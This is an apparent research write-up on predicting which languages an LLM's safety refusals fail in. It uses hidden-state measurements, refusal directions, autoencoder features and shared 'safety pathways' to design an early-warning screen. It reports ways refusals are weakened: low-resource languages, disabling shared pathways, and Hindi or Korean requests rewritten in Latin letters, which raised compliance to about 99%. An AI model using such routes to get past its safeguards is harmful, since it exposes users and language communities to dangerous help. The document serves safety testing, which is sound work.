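| Predictor | Hits | Misses | Likely reason for the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text online | Apertus-v1.5-8B fails most in Yoruba, Hausa, Zulu and Swahili | Qwen3.5-27B is safe in Amharic and Basque; Olmo-3.1-32B fails more in Greek than in Amharic | Models differ in their safety training and in how much of each language they learned |
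| A well-resourced or trained relative | Olmo-3.1-32B does nearly as well in Galician as in Spanish | Llama-3.1-8B improves greatly in Basque without a trained relative; Apertus-8B barely improves in Zulu despite training in Swahili | A model also has to know the language itself |
| Latin script | Most models do slightly better in Hindi than in Urdu, but neither uses the Latin script | Olmo-3.1-32B fails often in Albanian and Latvian but seldom in Chinese | What may matter is how much text a model has seen in each script |
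| Kind of harm | Seven models comply least with requests for harassment | The worst category differs between Apertus-8B and Apertus-70B | Safety examples probably cover some harms better than others |
| Low compliance in an earlier model | French is among the safer languages for both versions of Olmo | Welsh and Armenian look safe in the smaller Olmo but not in the larger one | The smaller model may not have understood the requests |

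## Using geometric measurements as an early warning

A developer releasing a model in 100 languages may be able to test its refusals thoroughly in only a few dozen. Measurements of hidden states could help choose which ones. The developer would learn from the tested languages how the measurements relate to failures, then flag untested languages whose measurements resemble those of languages where refusals failed. No one seems to have published a complete system of this kind, but most of its parts exist.

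Every part of the early warning requires access to the model's internals. Developers have this access for their own models, but outside testers have it only for models with public weights. The public interface of a commercial model normally returns text without hidden states. Measuring an open model instead would be a poor substitute, because the languages where safety behaviour fails differ so much between models.

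### Building the warning

Before taking any measurements, the developer must decide what counts as a failure, for example giving harmful help in response to more than 10% of harmful requests. Otherwise, the developer could end up choosing whichever definition the measurements predict best.

The easiest measurement is overall alignment with English, which needs only harmless text and its translations. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of ordinary transfer in African languages, compares five measures, including the average cosine between translations, the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour is their own translation, and CKA. The nearest-neighbour share suits refusal better than CKA because CKA ignores rotations and offsets.

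Scores for mismatched sentences are a useful baseline, but scoring above it does little to distinguish one language from another. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, true translations scored above shuffled ones at every layer in all 36 language pairs. A developer therefore has to compare the languages' scores with one another, using the same sentences for each.

The developer next prepares a small set of harmful and harmless requests in each language. The harmless requests should be worded similarly to the harmful ones, and speakers of each language should check that the translations keep their meaning. Ahnouch and Elaachak recommend deciding which requests count as equivalent before examining the model. Otherwise, a developer might discard a translation as faulty only because the model answered it.

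The set of labelled requests can be fairly small. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two of each kind were often enough to improve a classifier's threshold in a low-resource language.

The developer then chooses which layers to measure. The layer where removing the refusal direction reduces refusals most is a natural start, but the best layer for one measurement may be wrong for another. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined three models in eight languages. Signals linked to harmful replies were strongest in the late layers for nearly every language, but in Llama and Gemma the languages shared these signals most in the middle layers. Measuring several layers is therefore safer than relying on one.

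At these layers, the developer takes three measurements from the requests:

- Separability is the AUC of the harmfulness scores, including on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
- Direction is the cosine between the language's refusal direction and the English one, compared with the cosine between directions from two halves of the English set.
- Score shift is how far the average harmful request scores below its English version, along with the share of harmful requests that still exceed the refusal threshold.

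The last measurement can reveal failures even when the AUC is high. But a difference in scores between two translations is not itself a failure, because the model can still refuse both.

Raw scores are also on different scales in different models. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, the squared length of the English refusal direction was about 6 in Mistral, 16 in Llama and 319 in Qwen2.5. Dividing each score by the model's English value makes the scores easier to compare, but the developer still has to set thresholds for each model.

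To set a cut-off for a geometric measurement, the developer tests refusals directly in a few dozen languages and picks the value that best separates the languages where refusals fail from the rest. Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that this will work better in some models than in others. They calibrated a classifier of harmful requests on one low-resource language and applied it to another. Compared with new requests in the calibration language, its average F1 score in the other language fell from 0.912 to 0.908 in Gemma, from 0.843 to 0.792 in Qwen, and from 0.804 to 0.628 in Llama. These scores are for classifying requests, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a cut-off for classifying languages would carry over.

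Flagging a language whenever any measurement looks bad would cause many false alarms. If each of four independent measurements correctly passed 90% of the safe languages, all four together would pass only 0.9⁴, or 66%. A regression could combine the measurements into one predicted compliance rate, but a few dozen tested languages provide enough data for only one or two predictors.

The table lists what each step costs.

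| Step | Needed for each new language | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overall alignment | About 100 translated sentences | Very little where public translations exist |
| Checked requests | For example, 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests | Several hours of a speaker's time |
| Choice of layers | Nothing | A round of answers and grading for each layer, once per model |
| Separability, direction and score shift | The checked requests | One short run of the model per request |
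| Thresholds | Nothing | Direct tests in a few dozen languages for each model |

Only overall alignment is available before a speaker has checked any requests. It is also the measurement with the weakest link to refusal.

### Predicting how far detoxification carries over

The closest direct test of overall alignment concerns toxic text instead of refusals. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models on about 25,000 pairs of toxic and harmless English continuations. They gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. In mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

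Toxicity fell less in some languages than in others, and Li and colleagues tested whether the alignment of each language's representations with English could explain the difference. Using translations of 200 toxic prompts, they measured how often a prompt's hidden state retrieved the matching English prompt, averaged over the layers. This retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity. They report similar findings for Llama 2 and BLOOM.

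Alignment accounts for about 54% of the variation between languages in how much toxicity fell in mGPT. With only 17 languages, Fisher's method gives a 95% interval for the correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The four languages where toxicity fell least (Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech) also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the amount of text might have predicted the result just as well. None of the 17 languages was low-resource, because the program that scored toxicity did not cover any.

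In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) repeated the test on newer models with the same training method and kind of prompts. They compared sentence similarity with other predictors, including each language's share of Common Crawl. The table gives rank correlations with the change in toxicity. A negative number means toxicity fell more in languages with greater similarity to English or more text.

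| Model | Sentence similarity | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base version | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 0.08 | −0.44 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding, that toxicity falls more in languages more similar to English, holds only for the Gemma models. In Aya Expanse, toxicity fell less in the languages most similar to English. The amount of text in a language was a more consistent predictor than similarity, although similarity did slightly better in the base version of Gemma. Neither predictor worked well for the Aya models, whose developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages.

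The retest used the average cosine between translations, whereas Li and colleagues used retrieval accuracy. Average cosine was the weaker predictor of reading comprehension, so the change of measure may explain part of the disagreement. The reported significance also needs caution, because a correlation of −0.40 would not be significant with one observation for each of about 16 languages. The analysis probably counted several observations per language.

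After the training, Llama 3.1 also continued prompts in the wrong language more often. A developer who relied on predicted toxicity alone would not have noticed this side effect.

### Predicting the side effects of safety edits

Upadhyaya and Sikdar used a different kind of overlap to predict such side effects. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. In each language, they picked the five features most informative about whether the model's reply would be harmful and the five most informative about the prompt's language.

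To compare two sets of features A and B, they find the closest match in B for each feature in A and average the cosines:

overlap(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the direction of a feature in A, and wⱼ is the direction of a feature in B. If the best matches for two features have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, the overlap is 0.6.

The final calculation of this score uses only the autoencoder's weights and requires no generated text, but choosing the features takes thousands of prompts and graded replies in each language. The method also required training an autoencoder for each layer of Llama and Qwen, using 500 million tokens. A developer who has graded those replies already knows how often the model fails and does not need to predict it.

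The score predicts the damage from editing the features. In one experiment at layer 19, the researchers removed features linked to harmless replies in Vietnamese and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. The table shows the overlap between the Vietnamese and Chinese features and the effects of the edit.

| Model | Overlap | Fall in share of text in Vietnamese | Harmful replies | Fully fluent replies after the edit |
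|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.4 points | 26.5% → 20.1% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 5.1 points | 9.7% → 7.9% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 61.3 points | 19.6% → 15.6% | 64% |

The model wrote less in Vietnamese when the overlap was higher. In a control that supports this explanation, editing Qwen features that barely overlapped with the language features reduced the share of Vietnamese text by only about one percentage point, though the share of harmful replies also fell less, to 17.2%.

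Overlap did not predict how much safer the model became. Removing Llama's harm features reduced harmful replies to Deng and colleagues' requests by 6.8 to 7.2 points in English, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, although their overlap with the language features ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. Before the edit, harmful replies were least common in English, which had the lowest overlap. Overlap might therefore also be related to refusal failures, but four languages in one model are far too few to tell, and the researchers did not test this.

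### Why overlap does not guarantee transfer

A developer may also want to know whether planned safety training in English will carry over to other languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for "safety pathways", which are connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that matter for refusing harmful requests. Some of these pathways are the same in English as in another language.

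Disabling the shared pathways raised average compliance with translated harmful requests from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Disabling the same number of random pathways changed compliance by less than one percentage point. The models also tended to refuse more strongly in languages that shared more pathways with English. The shared pathways therefore matter for refusal, but their existence does not guarantee that training in English will strengthen refusals in other languages.

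Miao and colleagues explain why with gradients. The gradient of a training loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_en and g_sw be the English and Swahili gradients on the shared pathways. After one small step of size η on English examples, with Swahili examples given weight α, the Swahili loss changes by about

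ΔL_sw ≈ −η ( g_en · g_sw + α ‖g_sw‖² )

The first term depends on how well the gradients agree, and the second is the effect of training on Swahili itself. Suppose both languages use the same two weights, so the overlap is complete, and g_en is (2, 1). If g_sw is (1, 1), the dot product is 3 and English training also helps Swahili. If g_sw is (1, −2), the product is 0 and English training has no effect on it. If g_sw is (−1, 1), the product is −1 and English training makes Swahili refusals worse. Adding Swahili examples with α = 1 would change the last total to −1 + 2 = 1, so the Swahili loss would fall.

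When Miao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on English alone, its compliance with Deng and colleagues' requests fell from 12.3% to 3.9%. The same training hardly changed compliance in Qwen3-8B, which went from 22.8% to 23.4%. The 22.8% figure assumes that one table swapped Qwen's two starting figures, as a comparison with another table suggests. Adding translated examples lowered compliance to 2.3% in Gemma and 8.3% in Qwen.

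Gradient agreement could therefore serve as a warning before training begins. To measure it, the developer would need harmful requests with safe answers in each language, and about as much computation as a training step. But Miao and colleagues compared how strongly each neuron responded to harmful requests in the two languages, not the gradients themselves. They found positive agreement on the shared pathways in every language tested. No one has yet shown that languages with higher gradient agreement gain more from English training.

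They also trained Gemma on all but one language and tested it on the one left out. Across five left-out languages, average compliance with Deng and colleagues' requests fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. This is good evidence that the training carries over to new languages, but the experiment did not test a prediction of where it would fail.

### What would count as proof

A warning system has to predict failures in languages that played no part in building it. To test this, the developer would leave out one language at a time and choose the layer, the measures and the threshold again using the rest. Closely related languages should be left out together, because a model's results in Croatian, for example, would make its results in Bosnian easy to predict even if the geometry were uninformative.

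The predictions also have to be more accurate than a baseline that uses only the amount of text in each language. Suppose the baseline's estimate of the compliance rate in an omitted language is off by 10 points on average. The geometric measurements are worth having if adding them reduces the error to 7 points. If the error stays at 10, the developer can predict just as well from the number of web pages in each language.

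The baseline should also include syntactic distance. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, it was the best single predictor of how well two languages aligned (rank correlation −0.64), even though every model was trained on the same amount of text. An alignment score may therefore repeat information already in a public database.

A rule that works in one model may fail in another, because the geometry of the same language can differ greatly between models, as Swahili's refusal direction did between Llama and Qwen. A fair test would set the rule using several models and apply it unchanged to another, or else account for the effort of recalibrating it.

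The test requests should be new too. Aziz and colleagues tried their classifiers on Deng and colleagues' requests and on IndoSafety, a separate safety benchmark. The best Gemma classifier had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Deng and colleagues' requests and 0.90 on IndoSafety, while one for Llama reached 0.77 and 0.71. Guessing would score 0.5. These results for single requests are encouraging, but a warning system would have to pass the same test for whole languages.

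None of the published results meets this standard for refusal. Researchers have not tested the correlations between separability and compliance on languages beyond those used to find them, and the word-vector studies show that a correlation from a few language pairs can shrink in a larger sample. No published study appears to regress refusal failures on the older isomorphism measures, such as eigenvector similarity, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance or the singular value gap. Such a study would take fairly little work for models already tested in 60 languages, because only the geometric measurements are missing.

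### A screening example

Suppose a model's refusals are weak in 30 of 100 languages, and the warning has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the weak languages) and a specificity of 80% (it passes 80% of the others). It would flag 24 weak languages and 14 others. Of the 62 languages it passed, 6 would be weak.

A developer who can test only 38 languages would find 24 with weak refusals by using the geometric measurements to choose them, compared with about 11 by choosing at random. But almost one in ten of the languages that passed the geometric screen would still have weak refusals.

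The table shows how the result changes with the accuracy of the warning and the number of weak languages.

| Weak languages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weak ones flagged | False alarms | Weak ones among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 24 | 14 | 6 of 62 |
| 30 | 90% | 60% | 27 | 28 | 3 of 45 |
| 30 | 70% | 70% | 21 | 21 | 9 of 58 |
| 10 | 80% | 80% | 8 | 18 | 2 of 74 |

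A lower cut-off catches more weak languages but adds false alarms. It may well be the better choice, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary test, while a miss can leave a whole language community with an unsafe model. If few languages are weak, most flags are false alarms even if the accuracy stays the same.

The developer will not know the sensitivity precisely. If the tested languages include six weak ones and the warning flags five of them, the estimate is 83%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 36% to nearly 100%. If the warning flagged 24 of 30 weak languages, the interval would run from 61% to 92%.

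### What a pass can justify

A pass can justify testing a language later than the flagged ones or with fewer requests, but not releasing the model without testing that language at all. The developer should also test a random sample of the languages that passed, because otherwise nobody would discover the weak ones that the measurement missed. In the first example, testing 10 of the 62 at random would find at least one of the six weak languages about two times in three.

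A pass also applies only to the model version, script and kind of request measured. Ifebi and colleagues counted 15% compliance in Llama for ordinary Hindi translations and 99% when they rewrote the same requests in Latin letters. For Korean in Aya, the rates were 14% and 98%. These rates may include some harmless replies, but the differences are large enough to take seriously. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so measuring only its usual script would miss a common way of writing it.

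Direct testing is often the better choice once a speaker of the language has checked the requests. If checking a translated request takes two minutes and grading a reply takes another two, 64 requests would take a little over four hours. At 19 to 54 dollars an hour, the range professionals earned on one multilingual benchmark, this would cost about 80 to 230 dollars per language. Measuring hidden states instead of grading replies would save only the grading half of that cost.

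Such a small test can find severe failures but can't establish that a model is safe. If the model gave no harmful help with any of 32 harmful requests, its true rate of harmful help could still be almost 9%. The same result on 60 requests would lower that limit to about 5%.

The measurements are most useful when speakers of a language are hard to find, or when a developer has to check many versions of the same model. Once the developer has a set of requests, it can measure every new version during training without anyone grading replies. If the scores of harmful Amharic requests suddenly drop between two versions, the developer has good reason to ask an Amharic speaker to test the new one.
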